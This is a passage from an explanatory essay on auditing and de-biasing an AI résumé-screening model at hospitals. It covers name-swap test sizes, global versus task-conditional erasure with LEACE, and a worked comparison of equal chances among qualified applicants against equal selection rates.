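The hospital also requires that swapping names, in a test copy that still has them, change interview rates by no more than one percentage point. Checking this takes a larger test than Karvonen and Marks ran. If 5% of pairs receive different decisions, a gap measured on 222 pairs has a margin of error of about three points, and reducing the margin to one point takes about 1,900 pairs. The share of pairs that received different decisions ranged from 2% to 15% among the newer models in Gao and colleagues' audit, so the hospital has to measure that share for its own model.

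### Where two employers would part

The remaining choice is between global and task-conditional erasure. Suppose 1,200 men and 800 women apply, and the technicians would rate 30% of the men and 20% of the women as qualified. That makes 360 qualified men and 160 qualified women for 200 interviews. Assume each hospital's method works as intended and each hospital interviews only qualified people.

| | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Chance for a qualified man | Chance for a qualified woman |
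|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances among the qualified | 138 | 62 | 38% | 38% |
| Equal selection rates overall | 120 | 80 | 33% | 50% |

Equal selection rates for men and women and equal chances among the qualified can both fill every interview with a qualified person, so accuracy can't decide between them. One hospital might choose equal chances among the qualified because it trusts the technicians' ratings and doesn't want a qualified man to have a worse chance than a qualified woman. Another might notice that the ratings depend heavily on certificates that previous employers paid for, more often for men. If new staff can learn the same material in a few weeks, the ratings understate what many of the women could do, and equal selection rates may come closer to treating equally able applicants equally.

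The hospitals would fit their erasers to different data. The first could use pairs of résumés that differ only in names and pronouns. Because the qualifications in each pair are the same, they cancel out of the difference in averages, and the edit leaves most of the real difference in certificates intact. The second could fit LEACE to the vectors of actual applicants, labeled with the gender they reported. That would also remove average differences in certificates from linear scores, but the hospital would still have to check whether equal average scores produced equal selection rates.

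Either hospital could help narrow the disagreement by hiring some people without certificates and comparing their work with that of certified hires after six months. If they did as well, the first hospital would have reason to change its definition of "qualified". If they did worse, the second would need another reason for its policy, such as a duty to offset unequal access to training. That reason could carry legal risk in the United States. Each hospital should therefore state in its decision record whether it doubts the ratings or accepts them but objects to the inequality behind them.
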